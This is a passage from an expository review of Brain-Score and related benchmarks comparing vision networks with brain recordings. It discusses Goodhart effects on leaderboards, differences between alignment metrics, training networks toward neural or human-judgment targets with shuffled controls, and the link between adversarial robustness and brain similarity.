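AlexNet predicted inferior temporal cortex slightly better than ResNet-101 did, but it ranked far below ResNet-101 because of its behavioral score. Across all 25 networks, behavioral scores spanned 0.21, while the V4 and inferior temporal scores each spanned about 0.06. Because Brain-Score weighted these scores equally, behavior determined much of the order in a ranking that many people read as a comparison with the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged that averaging without rescaling may penalize the tests with low variance.

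The platform later added data from earlier visual areas. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes recordings of 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, on which the software scores networks with the same 25-component regression. Some of the data are private. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) explains that a laboratory can let the platform score networks on its data without releasing the data. According to Brain-Score's project page, users can run only a limited set of public benchmarks on their own computers and have to submit a network to the website for the rest.

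### How a ranking optimizes a score

Brain-Score's developers wrote in 2018 that experimental constraints still prevented them from using it to train a model. Researchers can select networks by their scores without such training, but selection is subject to regressional Goodhart. Each recording covers only a small sample of a brain area's neurons and of possible images, so the top-scoring network may rank first partly because it happens to suit that sample.

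The Brain-Score leaderboard held 219 networks around the time of its 2022 competition. If all of them were equally good models, and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.028 too high on average. For comparison, the gap between first and second place in that competition was 0.027. The standard deviation is an assumption, and related networks tend to share their errors, which would shrink the effect.

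Choosing a layer is also selection. For most networks in the 2018 ranking, Schrimpf and colleagues scored layers at several depths and reported the best one for each brain area. The exception was their own CORnet-S, for which they had fixed the matching layers beforehand. If the errors of different layers were independent, the best of 8 equally good layers would score about 1.4 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real advantage of a deep network is smaller.

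Cross-validation does not prevent any of this, because every submitted network is ranked on the same pictures and neurons. Keeping the data private helps more, because nobody can fit a network to data they cannot see. But submitters still learn their scores and can use them to decide what to change before the next attempt. Huang and colleagues still used the 168 inferior temporal neurons from 2018 as a benchmark in their 2026 experiments.

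Publication is a further stage of selection. In the 2022 results, the top three entries have a description and a citation, while the fourth and fifth have neither.

### Recognition accuracy stops helping

Before the Brain-Score leaderboard existed, researchers had found that networks with higher object recognition accuracy also predicted neural responses better. The 2018 ranking confirmed this for networks with ImageNet accuracy below 70%, among which accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.92. Above 70%, the correlation was no longer significant, and PNASNet, the most accurate network in the ranking, came 13th.

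A correlation usually weakens when the range of accuracies narrows, so the missing correlation alone doesn't prove that accuracy had stopped mattering. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported a stronger pattern among 104 networks. As ImageNet accuracy rose over recent years, prediction of the neurons in three of the board's inferior temporal recordings got worse.

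They then tested 135 networks on recordings outside the official benchmark, from two monkeys that had seen color photographs at many positions, and found the same trade-off. ConvNeXt tiny, a small network with 74.3% accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. Training without labels or for robustness did not help. Networks with extra training on which parts of a picture matter to people did predict the responses better, so the trade-off can be avoided.

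The new recordings cover only 14 pictures per monkey and about 30 neurons per site, and every site was in a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces. But they agree with the leaderboard's own data, which were collected with different pictures.

This is a case of extremal Goodhart, but the proxy that failed was recognition accuracy rather than Brain-Score. Engineers had optimized the networks for accuracy on ImageNet, and higher accuracy went with better neural prediction only up to a point. Brain-Score exposed the problem, so Linsley and colleagues' result is partly evidence that the leaderboard was useful.

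### A network built for the board

The dual-stream Transformer that led on V4 is an example of deliberate work on the ranking. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* explains how its designers chose the architecture and training. They wanted a network that processes images at several resolutions because earlier work had linked this to high Brain-Scores. They added adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, because it had made other networks' errors more like human errors. They also trained on rotated images. They did not fit the network to neural data, but their design drew on what had scored well before.

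They submitted four versions of the same architecture to the 2022 competition.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | V1 | V2 | V4 | Inferior temporal | Behavior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 83.1% | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
| rotated images | 79.2% | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 | 0.458 |
| adversarial | 64.6% | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
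| both | 73.5% | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.488 |

The last version came second in the competition and sixth on the overall leaderboard, and its V4 score of 0.514 was the highest of any network at the time. Its recognition accuracy was almost ten points lower than the standard version's.

This version scored higher than the standard version on all five benchmarks, so it probably did not merely fit the quirks of one recording. It also resisted a kind of adversarial attack that was not part of its training. The paper treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient for biological plausibility, which seems right for a network whose attention mechanism has no obvious counterpart in visual cortex.

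The competition's ranking also depends on the weights. Averaging only the four neural scores would leave the first two places unchanged but reverse the order of the third, fourth and fifth.

### The board in 2026

The platform has grown considerably since then. BERG's *brainscore vision*, the documentation of a tool that reuses the board's networks, describes hundreds of vision models and many benchmarks covering different brain regions, species and recording methods. Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories*, a listing of open-source projects, reports that the evaluation framework has more than 100 benchmarks and was last changed in June 2026. A Transformer near the top of the ranking was still a surprise in 2022, but by September 2026, according to Huang and colleagues, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters led the neural part of the board.

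They tested how much that leading network's score could change while its outputs stayed nearly the same. Their method finds directions in which a small change to the weights hardly affects the outputs, steps along them to raise or lower the neural score, and then corrects the outputs with a few steps of ordinary gradient descent. Because the official regression is hard to differentiate, they used a simpler ridge regression score to choose the steps and the official formula only to measure the result.

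The leading network's inferior temporal score was 0.618 when steered down and 0.719 when steered up, a larger difference than the 0.074 between the best and worst of seven architectures measured in the same way. The network kept the same top answer on at least 94% of the images. A plain vision transformer, the lowest scorer of the seven, moved between 0.546 and 0.627 on images not used for steering. Inferior temporal scores moved this much, but scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed.

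### Overfitting, or a score that no longer separates networks

A network has overfitted the leaderboard if it predicts neural responses well for the leaderboard's neurons and pictures but less well for new pictures and new neurons from the same brain area. A score has stopped discriminating if networks that differ in important ways get nearly the same value on both old and new data. New recordings would reveal overfitting, but they would not make such a score any better for distinguishing networks.

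Huang and colleagues provide clear evidence that someone can overfit the official score on purpose. The leading network's score range shrank from 0.101 to 0.039 on neurons and pictures not used for steering. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but more than half of the change in score seems to have been specific to the steering data. The rest carried over to the new data, so overfitting does not explain all of it.

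None of the studies discussed here shows the same for ordinary submissions. To test whether the highest scores would drop, researchers would need new recordings from the same brain areas, made after the networks were submitted. Some sets of networks in the Re-Align Challenge scored much lower on the hidden pictures, which is a reason to expect some drop. The closest thing to such a test on neurons is Linsley and colleagues' new recordings, where the leaderboard's main pattern held up.

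The evidence that Brain-Score distinguishes poorly between models is much stronger. When Han and colleagues scored markedly different architectures on Brain-Score's recordings, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03. The exception was V1, where networks built to copy known properties of that area scored significantly higher than the rest. So a design that is right about something specific can still score better.

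Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, studied why different networks get similar scores. They used RSA to compare nine networks, with 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters, with brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 pictures. They tested each network before and after training on object recognition, and with and without a fitted reweighting of its features and layers.

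Trained networks explained 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting then improved the match by a further 124%. After training and fitting, all nine networks did equally well, both in primary visual cortex and in inferior temporal cortex. The researchers tested the fitted networks on new pictures and new people, so the high scores do not come from overfitting in the usual sense.

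The large effect of fitting suggests that the networks had learned many of the right features but in the wrong proportions. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the architectures' shared properties, such as layers of filters that each cover a small part of the image, matter more than their differences. That may be true of the brain as well. But a test with 62 pictures could miss real differences between the networks, and fitting, which corrects the proportions, removes a difference that might have separated them.

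### Rankings that depend on the measure

When networks have nearly equal scores, small changes can reorder them, so the choice of measure matters more. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) compares such measures using Brain-Score's table of results, which has a row for each network and a column for each benchmark, in neural, behavioral and engineering groups. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, cite this line of work, including a 2024 study by Soni and colleagues, for the finding that different alignment measures rank models inconsistently.

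Höfling and colleagues also compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second clips. They counted a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score lay within the 95% confidence interval of the best model's average. Most brain regions had several equivalent models, which differed in architecture, training data and purpose. With only ten people the intervals are fairly wide, so a larger study might separate some of these models.

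As a remedy, they propose looking at more than one region at a time. Each brain region has a characteristic pattern of similarity to all the other regions, and this pattern is highly stable across people. A model layer that really corresponds to a region should reproduce that region's pattern.

For example, suppose a region in one person's brain has similarity scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 with three regions in another person's brain, the first of which is its counterpart. Two model layers both score 0.5 with that counterpart, so they tie in an ordinary ranking. If the first layer scores 0.4 and 0.1 with the other two regions, its three scores correlate perfectly with the brain region's. If the second layer scores 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation is only about 0.05.

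Höfling and colleagues found that even top-ranked models often failed this test, and that models with equivalent ordinary scores differed sharply on it. The result comes from a single set of scans and mostly concerns RSA, which they used for the main pattern analysis. It doesn't show what the models get wrong, but it is harder to dismiss than a low score because other people's brains pass the same test with the same measure.

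The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, makes the broader objection that the field has no agreed definition of a good model, adopted neural prediction as a proxy without justifying it, and then "overfit to this proxy". The paper opens with a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit they were supposed to explain.

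"Overfit" here means that the most predictive model could predict new neurons perfectly well and still be wrong about how the circuit works. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, criticize Brain-Score on similar grounds. They ran a controlled experiment on the inferior temporal recording to find which visual features drive the predictions, and concluded that good predictions are a poor measure of alignment. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* also warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity, because regression scores are asymmetric.

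### The builders' replies

To guard against overfitting, Schrimpf and colleagues, who built Brain-Score, proposed in 2020 to limit how often someone can see a test score, for instance to once a week, and to use cross-validation to estimate how well scores would generalize. They also wanted to keep adding benchmarks, so that a network fitted to one experiment would fail on the next. If a network ever satisfied enough benchmarks and also did well on the newest, they wrote, it might have "overfit" the entire domain, and the project would then have succeeded.

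Brain-Score's builders base most of their case on the number and variety of its benchmarks. In the 2018 data, behavioral scores correlated at 0.66 with V4 scores and 0.86 with inferior temporal scores, which the builders took as evidence that each benchmark adds its own constraint. If there were 100 equally weighted benchmarks, a lucky gain of 0.10 on one of them would raise the average by only 0.001.

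New recordings are a good answer to overfitting on particular neurons or pictures, but a weaker answer to the other objections, because they are scored with the same kind of regression and so have the same limitations. If the regression can turn many different networks into equally good predictors of V4, it can probably do the same for the next area. Adding different kinds of tests would help more than adding more varied data. Brain-Score's builders planned to do this too, and their 2018 list of future benchmarks includes anatomy, the timing of responses and the effects of interfering with a circuit. They also said that they would concentrate on the benchmarks that best separate the models.

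Yamins, a co-author of the 2018 paper, and Nayebi give a different reply. They point out that the early, middle and late layers of a network tend to best predict the early, middle and late visual areas, respectively. A network that predicted well merely because it had many dimensions would not be expected to show this order. This is a serious argument against dismissing all the scores as an effect of flexible fitting. They acknowledge that the pattern has exceptions. The dual-stream Transformer used the same layer for V1, V2 and V4, and Höfling and colleagues' results suggest that the correspondence is looser than the order of the layers implies.

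### Another brain as the standard

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a different standard for success. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires a model's internal representations to be as similar to a brain's as another brain's are, under the same measure.

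Comparing brains with each other gives a more realistic limit than the noise ceiling because it allows for individual differences. The noise ceiling reflects only how consistently each neuron responds when the same animal sees the same picture again, and a single model may not be able to predict every monkey's neurons that well, as the 2018 paper already warned. Unlike an open-ended ranking, the comparison also gives developers a point beyond which a higher score is not clearly an improvement.

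Höfling and colleagues applied the test in two ways, predicting a person's brain responses either from those of one other person or from the average of the remaining nine people. With regression, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between brains in almost all regions. With RSA, they found no comparable sign that models had reached the limit. Whether today's models pass therefore depends on the measure, and the regression version can no longer rank the models that pass.

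A model can match a person's brain responses more closely than another person's scan does without being more brain-like than a real brain. The model has an advantage because its responses contain no measurement noise, while one person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's. Averaging the scans of nine people reduces the noise but also blurs individual differences.

So the test still needs a way to choose the measure. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses this by basing the comparison on the maps that relate one animal's responses to another's. Höfling and colleagues describe the aim as finding measures that are specific without being prohibitively strict. They also suggest matching the standard to the claim. Ordinary scores could suffice for a model used as a tool to predict neural responses, but a claim that the model computes as the brain does would need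 stronger evidence, such as reproducing the patterns across regions.

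## Training networks towards brain data and human judgments

Teams that compete on Brain-Score can select networks without training them on neural data. Other researchers add brain recordings or human judgments to the training loss. If the network then becomes more robust or learns new tasks more easily, it may have learned something from the brain data or judgments, or almost any extra constraint might have had the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to train a second network towards a target with the wrong content. Some of the experiments below included this comparison, and the results often cast doubt on the first explanation.

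### Mouse visual cortex

Li and colleagues applied the mouse similarity penalty described earlier to a ResNet18. They averaged the target similarities over eight recording sessions and weighted each neuron by its signal-to-noise ratio, so neurons that responded inconsistently to the same picture contributed little. They gave the similarity loss a weight of 20 relative to the classification loss.

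They then added random noise to the test pictures. At the highest noise level, the ordinary network classified about 20% of them correctly, and the network trained towards the mouse brain data classified about 50%. On clean pictures, the network trained towards the brain data was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. The benefit grew steadily with the weight of the similarity loss, and a larger network trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

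Li and colleagues also attacked the networks by searching for the smallest change to each of 1,000 pictures that would make a network misclassify it. The table gives the median size of that change for four networks, so higher numbers mean more robustness. One network's control target was a shuffled version of the mouse similarities, and another's was the similarities in a layer of VGG19, an image classifier.

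| Target of the similarity loss | Largest change to any pixel | Euclidean size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse target gave the best result on both measures. But the shuffled target, which contains no correct information about which pictures looked alike to the mice, produced about half the improvement. Both control targets also helped on noisy pictures, though less than the mouse target did.

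Li and colleagues evaluated the trained networks' accuracy but did not report how closely the networks matched the mice on pictures outside the training set. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty changed the network's behavior, but not how mouse-like its features became in general. The fifth convolutional layer usually came to dominate the similarity loss, but in some runs the first or the ninth did. Li and colleagues suggest that the dominant layer is usually whichever is easiest to adjust during training. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that this layer corresponds to mouse visual cortex.

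### Macaque inferior temporal cortex

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained the late layers of CORnet-S to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, using a loss based on CKA. In their example settings, all the loss terms have equal weight.

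Training made the networks more similar to inferior temporal cortex for animals and images that it had not used. According to the summary in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), the networks also became more robust to adversarial attacks and agreed better with human behavior on several benchmarks.

Testing on other animals is a much better test than testing only on other images. Copying quirks specific to the recorded neurons would not improve a network's match to a different monkey, so at least part of what the network learned must be common to macaques.

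That common part could still be fairly coarse. Inferior temporal cortex separates broad object categories, and CKA gives most weight to large components, so a network could raise its score on new animals by strengthening a few category distinctions. It also doesn't follow that the greater similarity made the network more robust.

### What a naive fit to human judgments destroys

The clearest case of a similarity loss that raised its score but damaged the network comes from human judgments. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made among pictures of 1,854 objects. Avitan and Golan's test used the same kind of judgment.

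Choosing the odd one out amounts to saying that the other two pictures are the most similar pair. If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity between pictures $a$ and $b$ in the network, the probability that the network assigns to leaving $a$ and $b$ together, out of three pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, is

$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

For example, if the similarity is 2 for cat and dog and 0 for the two pairs that include a truck, the probability that the truck is the odd one out is $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 79%. The loss, $L_{\text{human}}$, is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to people's choices.

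Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the network and trained only a square matrix $W$ and a shift, which they applied to the network's last representation. Their naive version minimized $L_{\text{human}}+\gamma\|W\|_F^2$. The second term penalizes large weights, and they chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation.

The experiments mainly used versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. One experiment measured how often a picture's nearest neighbor in a CLIP vision transformer's original representation was still its nearest neighbor after the transformation. Across 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the naive fit preserved only 12.2% of the nearest neighbors.

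To prevent this, they changed the objective to

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{human}}+\beta\,L_{\text{local}}+\gamma\,\|W-cI\|_F^2,$$

where $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. For each ImageNet picture, $L_{\text{local}}$ converts its similarities to all the other pictures into a probability distribution in which close neighbors get most of the weight. It penalizes the transformed representation when its distribution differs from the original one. The last term now pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave the representation unchanged except for its scale. This version preserved 76.3% of the nearest neighbors.

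The next table compares the versions for a CLIP vision transformer. The odd-one-out accuracy is for objects left out of the fit, and the RSA score uses a separate set of human judgments. In the few-shot tasks, a classifier has to learn each class from five examples. In anomaly detection, it has to detect pictures that don't belong to a given class.

| | Original | Naive fit | Fit with local term |
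|---|---|---|---|
| odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| RSA with other human judgments | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| anomaly detection (area under the ROC curve) | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The two fits agree with people equally well, so the first two rows give no reason to prefer either. But the naive fit lowered the network's few-shot accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the other raised it by two. The improvement in similarity was real, since it carried over to new objects and new judgments, but the similarity score doesn't measure the few-shot accuracy that the naive fit lost.

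Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 rarely resemble each other closely, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories such as animals or food. The human loss doesn't penalize the network for representing different breeds of cat alike, and the penalty on large weights favors shrinking any direction that the choices don't require. A classifier with five examples per class then has to find fine distinctions that the transformation has shrunk to almost nothing.

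Muttenthaler and colleagues' analysis fits this account. They used CKA to compare the original representation, the naive fit and the fit with the local term. The fit with the local term was more similar to the naive fit than to the original, both on the full representations and on only the ten largest principal components. On only the remaining 758 components, it was more similar to the original. CKA on the full representations would therefore have grouped the useful fit with the harmful one, because the two differed in the smaller components.

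Most of the improvement came from changing what the penalty pulls $W$ towards. A third version, which pulled $W$ towards a multiple of the identity but had no local term, already preserved 73.7% of the nearest neighbors. This increase from 12.2% is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who fine-tunes an existing network, since it required changing only one term.

The gains were largest on tasks that depend on broad categories. With the local term, the CLIP transformer in the table improved from 65.3% to 71.9% at sorting pictures into 13 broad groups, but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on the hundred finer classes of CIFAR-100. Two other CLIP transformers, trained on different collections of images and text, lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of textures. Networks trained on ImageNet labels improved only on tasks with broad groups. The networks seem to have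 learned little beyond what the judgments contained.

### An EEG gap that shrank for the wrong reason

Brain–computer interfaces translate brain activity into commands, but a decoder trained on some people usually works poorly on others. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady, 2026) tested whether a network would represent five imagined movements more consistently across people if the loss rewarded it for doing so. Participants imagined moving a hand, both hands, the feet or the tongue while eight scalp electrodes recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG). The experiment found no benefit, although one common way of reading the results would have suggested a success.

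They added $\lambda(1-\mathrm{CKA})$ to the classification loss, with CKA measured between people. They tried four values of $\lambda$ with three random seeds each, and trained each version 19 times, leaving out a different person each time. To measure success, they used held-out data to compute each person's RDM of the five movements, then averaged the Spearman correlations between pairs of people's RDMs. They also computed a noise ceiling, which here is the correlation of each person's RDM with the average RDM of everyone else.

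The values are averages over the three seeds, with standard deviations where they matter most. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| $\lambda$ | Decoding accuracy | Agreement between people (RSA) | Noise ceiling | Gap to the ceiling | Highest CKA in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | 0.153 ± 0.085 | 0.326 ± 0.113 | 0.173 | – |
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.170 ± 0.076 | 0.347 ± 0.103 | 0.177 | 0.541 |
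| 10 | 0.234 | 0.118 ± 0.035 | 0.256 ± 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.545 |
| 30 | 0.236 | 0.135 ± 0.023 | 0.252 ± 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.544 |

Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=30$, the gap between the score and the ceiling shrank by a third, but only because the ceiling fell more than the score did. The ceiling, measured as agreement between people, fell from 0.153 to 0.135. Researchers often take the ceiling as the best score that noisy data permit, so a smaller gap looks like progress even when the score has fallen.

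Dividing by the ceiling, as Brain-Score does, would not have exposed the problem, because agreement also rose as a percentage of the ceiling, from 47% at $\lambda=0$ to 54% at $\lambda=30$.

When a network is compared with a fixed brain recording, training the network can't change the ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on the recording. Here, every person's RDM came from the network's own features, so training could lower the ceiling by making the RDMs less reliable. If the features turned into pure noise, agreement and the ceiling would both drop to zero, and the gap between them would disappear.

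The experiment doesn't show that the CKA loss did harm. The seed accounted for 57–69% of the variance in these measures, and $\lambda$ for only 13–29%. Without the similarity loss, the ceiling in single runs ranged from 0.252 to 0.456, so a single seed can by chance give a ceiling as low as the average at $\lambda=30$. The slightly higher agreement at $\lambda=1$ doesn't show that the loss helped, either. Each RDM also contains only ten distances, which makes the correlations unstable.

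A larger weight $\lambda$ would probably not have helped. CKA rose by about 0.04 during training whether $\lambda$ was 1 or 30, and it stopped near 0.545. Notaro and colleagues compare this with Davari and colleagues' finding that CKA can change without a change in function. They also stress that they tested only one architecture on one group of people, so the result does not prove that such a loss must fail.

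A gap can also shrink because measured agreement is too high. To show this, Notaro and colleagues made artificial data for twelve imaginary people whose true agreement was 0.30. A small network trained on the data gave a measured agreement of 0.46. They then adjusted each person's features so that the variances and correlations between features matched a common reference. Measured agreement rose to 0.84, and the gap fell from 0.165 to 0.061. When they gave all twelve people the same true structure, the same adjustment raised measured agreement from 0.69 to 0.95, this time recovering agreement that was really there. The true agreement between real people is unknown, so the two cases would look alike.

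Decoding results can also change while the RSA score stays the same. In another part of the study, Notaro and colleagues shifted each person's data to a common center before decoding. Without the shift, a classifier identified which person a single trial came from 96% of the time; with it, accuracy fell to chance. Decoding across people also tended to improve. The distance they used is invariant to that kind of shift, so the RDMs stayed the same to within rounding error, and an unchanged RSA score would not have shown that the procedure did nothing.

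### Shuffled targets, matched noise and other networks' features

A similarity loss can regularize a network, and so help it, even if the loss's target is useless as a description of the brain. Suppose the loss penalizes squared differences between the network's similarities and the target's, and the target's values have nothing to do with the pictures. A network that can't memorize millions of pairs does best by giving every pair the average target value. After centering, that average is close to zero, so the loss pushes the network to make all pictures about equally different from one another. This may well discourage it from relying on a few fragile features. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this is why their shuffled target helped.

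The usual controls remove different information from the target. Shuffling the pictures' labels preserves the similarity table's structure, including the variances of its principal components, but assigns it to the wrong pictures. Shuffling the table's individual entries preserves only the collection of values. Li and colleagues don't specify which kind of shuffling they used. Researchers can also replace the recording with random responses that have similar statistics, ideally the same variance along each principal component. If a network trained on a control target improves as much as one trained on the real data, the improvement can't be due to the brain's specific responses to each picture.

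Another network's features make a harder control, because they contain sensible information about the pictures that doesn't come from a brain. In Li and colleagues' experiment, VGG19's features helped less than the mouse target, which suggests that not every reasonable description of the pictures would have done as well. The team chose a layer that earlier work had found most similar to animal V1, which made the comparison demanding, but they tested only one layer of one network.

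As a control, they computed the target from the recorded responses instead of the predicted ones, and robustness did not improve as much. They reasonably attribute this to noise, since similarities from single trials correlated at only 0.39 with those from repeated trials, while the predicted similarities correlated at 0.73. But the successful target was computed from a network's features. That network was a heavily regularized three-layer convolutional predictor, and some of the robustness may have come from its smoothness rather than from the mouse data. To test this, it would help to train the same kind of predictor on responses unrelated to a brain, such as those of random filters, and use its output as the target.

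In other studies of primary visual cortex, control data improved networks about as much as brain recordings did. Jain and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Federer and colleagues, who trained CORnet-Z, a small relative of CORnet-S, on CIFAR-100 while aligning its first stage with V1 recordings. The network classified objects more accurately and coped better with mislabeled training pictures, but aligning it with random data that had similar statistics, or with shuffled targets, gave comparable improvements. Pirlot and colleagues reported a similar result with matched noise in 2022, using a different loss.

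In Federer and colleagues' study, constraining the network with V1 data helped only in early layers and did harm in later ones. Jain and colleagues see this as support for the correspondence between early layers and V1. But random data worked equally well in the early layers, so the pattern could instead mean that early layers tolerate an extra constraint better. Testing random data in the later layers as well would distinguish the two explanations.

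Jain and colleagues also mention a study in which a VGG-19 network became more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption, and improved steadily as the researchers added more V1 data. The V1 data may have caused the improvement, but adding more random data might produce a similar trend.

Jain and colleagues compared three losses for aligning three stages of CORnet-Z with recordings from macaque V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex. The V4 and inferior temporal data came from the experiment that also supplied Brain-Score's first benchmarks. Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) maximizes the correlation between the network's responses and the recordings after nonlinear transformations of both. InfoNCE trains the network to make its response to a picture more similar to the recording for that picture than to other recordings. VICReg brings the responses and recordings together while keeping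 the features of each varied and uncorrelated with one another.

The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9, kept the one with the best accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, and trained each version with ten seeds. They tested the networks on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation.

| Loss, with all three areas | Corruptions with improved robustness | Effect of randomizing the neural data |
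|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | mild |
| InfoNCE | 2 of 19 | none |
| DCCA | 0 of 19 | strong |

The content of the recordings evidently didn't matter for InfoNCE. This makes sense if the loss mainly trains the network to tell the pictures in a batch apart, which it can do with almost any set of distinct targets. DCCA did depend on the content, but with all three areas it brought no improvement. Only VICReg showed both a benefit and sensitivity to the real data, and both were modest.

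Each loss also passed the main network's responses through one small trainable network and the recordings through another, each ending in only ten units, before comparing them. Training could therefore lower the loss partly by adjusting these small networks, including the one that determines which aspects of the recordings are compared. Jain and colleagues used all their neural data for training, so the experiment can't show whether the main network came to resemble new recordings more closely.

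As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each person's choice with one of the two pictures the person had not chosen, then fitted the transformation with the local term again. Either the representation didn't change or performance on the other tasks dropped substantially. The original improvements therefore depended on what people had chosen, which is stronger evidence that the content of the human data matters than most of the brain studies offer. But the control doesn't show that the information had to come from people's similarity judgments. Category labels from a dictionary, with cats and dogs under "animal", might provide much of the same broad structure with less effort.

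The EEG study compared its CKA loss only with runs at $\lambda=0$, not with a shuffled or random target. That control would have been important for interpreting an improvement in agreement, but agreement didn't improve.

### Is robustness evidence of correspondence?

A gain in robustness is weak evidence that a network's features have become more brain-like, because networks often become robust in other ways. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a network given adversarial training without mouse data withstood changes of up to 0.029 to each pixel, more than eight times the 0.0034 that the network trained on mouse data withstood.

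It also isn't obvious that neurons are especially robust. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. They couldn't calculate how each pixel affects a real neuron, so they fitted a network to the neurons, computed attacks on the network, and showed the resulting images to the monkey. They then used the neurons' responses to improve the network, and repeated the process over six days.

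The 21 recording sites were about ten times less sensitive to small image changes than the units of a standard ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because an attack computed from an imperfect model of a neuron can only underestimate the neuron's sensitivity. Tiny changes to a picture of a dog could make a site respond as strongly as it did to the kind of object that normally produced its strongest response.

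A network that copied these neurons perfectly would therefore have units about as sensitive as those of existing robust networks, and making the units even less sensitive would make them less like the neurons. This comparison applies to single recording sites, and the monkey's perception may be steadier because it draws on many neurons whose errors can partly cancel.

Robust networks and brains do seem to be sensitive to some of the same things. When Guo and colleagues compared networks as starting points for a model of their neurons, an adversarially trained one was best. Earlier research cited by Reznik and colleagues, whose own study is discussed below, found that images designed with the help of robust networks have predictable effects on human perception and on neurons in monkeys.

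Adversarial training can make networks more similar to each other without making them more similar to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures how strongly each system's response to a picture favors one category over another, and correlates these strengths between systems. For nine adversarially trained networks, the correlation with macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex was 0.27, slightly lower than for ordinary networks. Networks with similar adversarial training correlated at 0.69 with each other, but they had become much less similar to ordinary networks.

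The link between Brain-Score results and robustness is also weak across many networks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 networks from Brain-Score's collection and compared each network's accuracy under attack with its scores on 106 benchmarks. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. The average behavioral score explained 7%, and only for the weakest attacks.

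Some individual benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness. V1 and V2 responses to textures were among the strongest, as were tests of whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture. So robustness may go together with particular similarities to the brain, which averaging over many benchmarks would hide. With 106 benchmarks, however, a few strong correlations are likely to be partly luck, and correlations across existing networks can't show what would happen if a network were trained to score higher on one of these benchmarks.

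The most direct test uses human judgments. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four highly robust image classifiers and generated 1,008 pictures to which two of them confidently assigned different categories, such as lion and garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, and each picture received ten judgments.

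Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers' agreement with them stayed near 50%.

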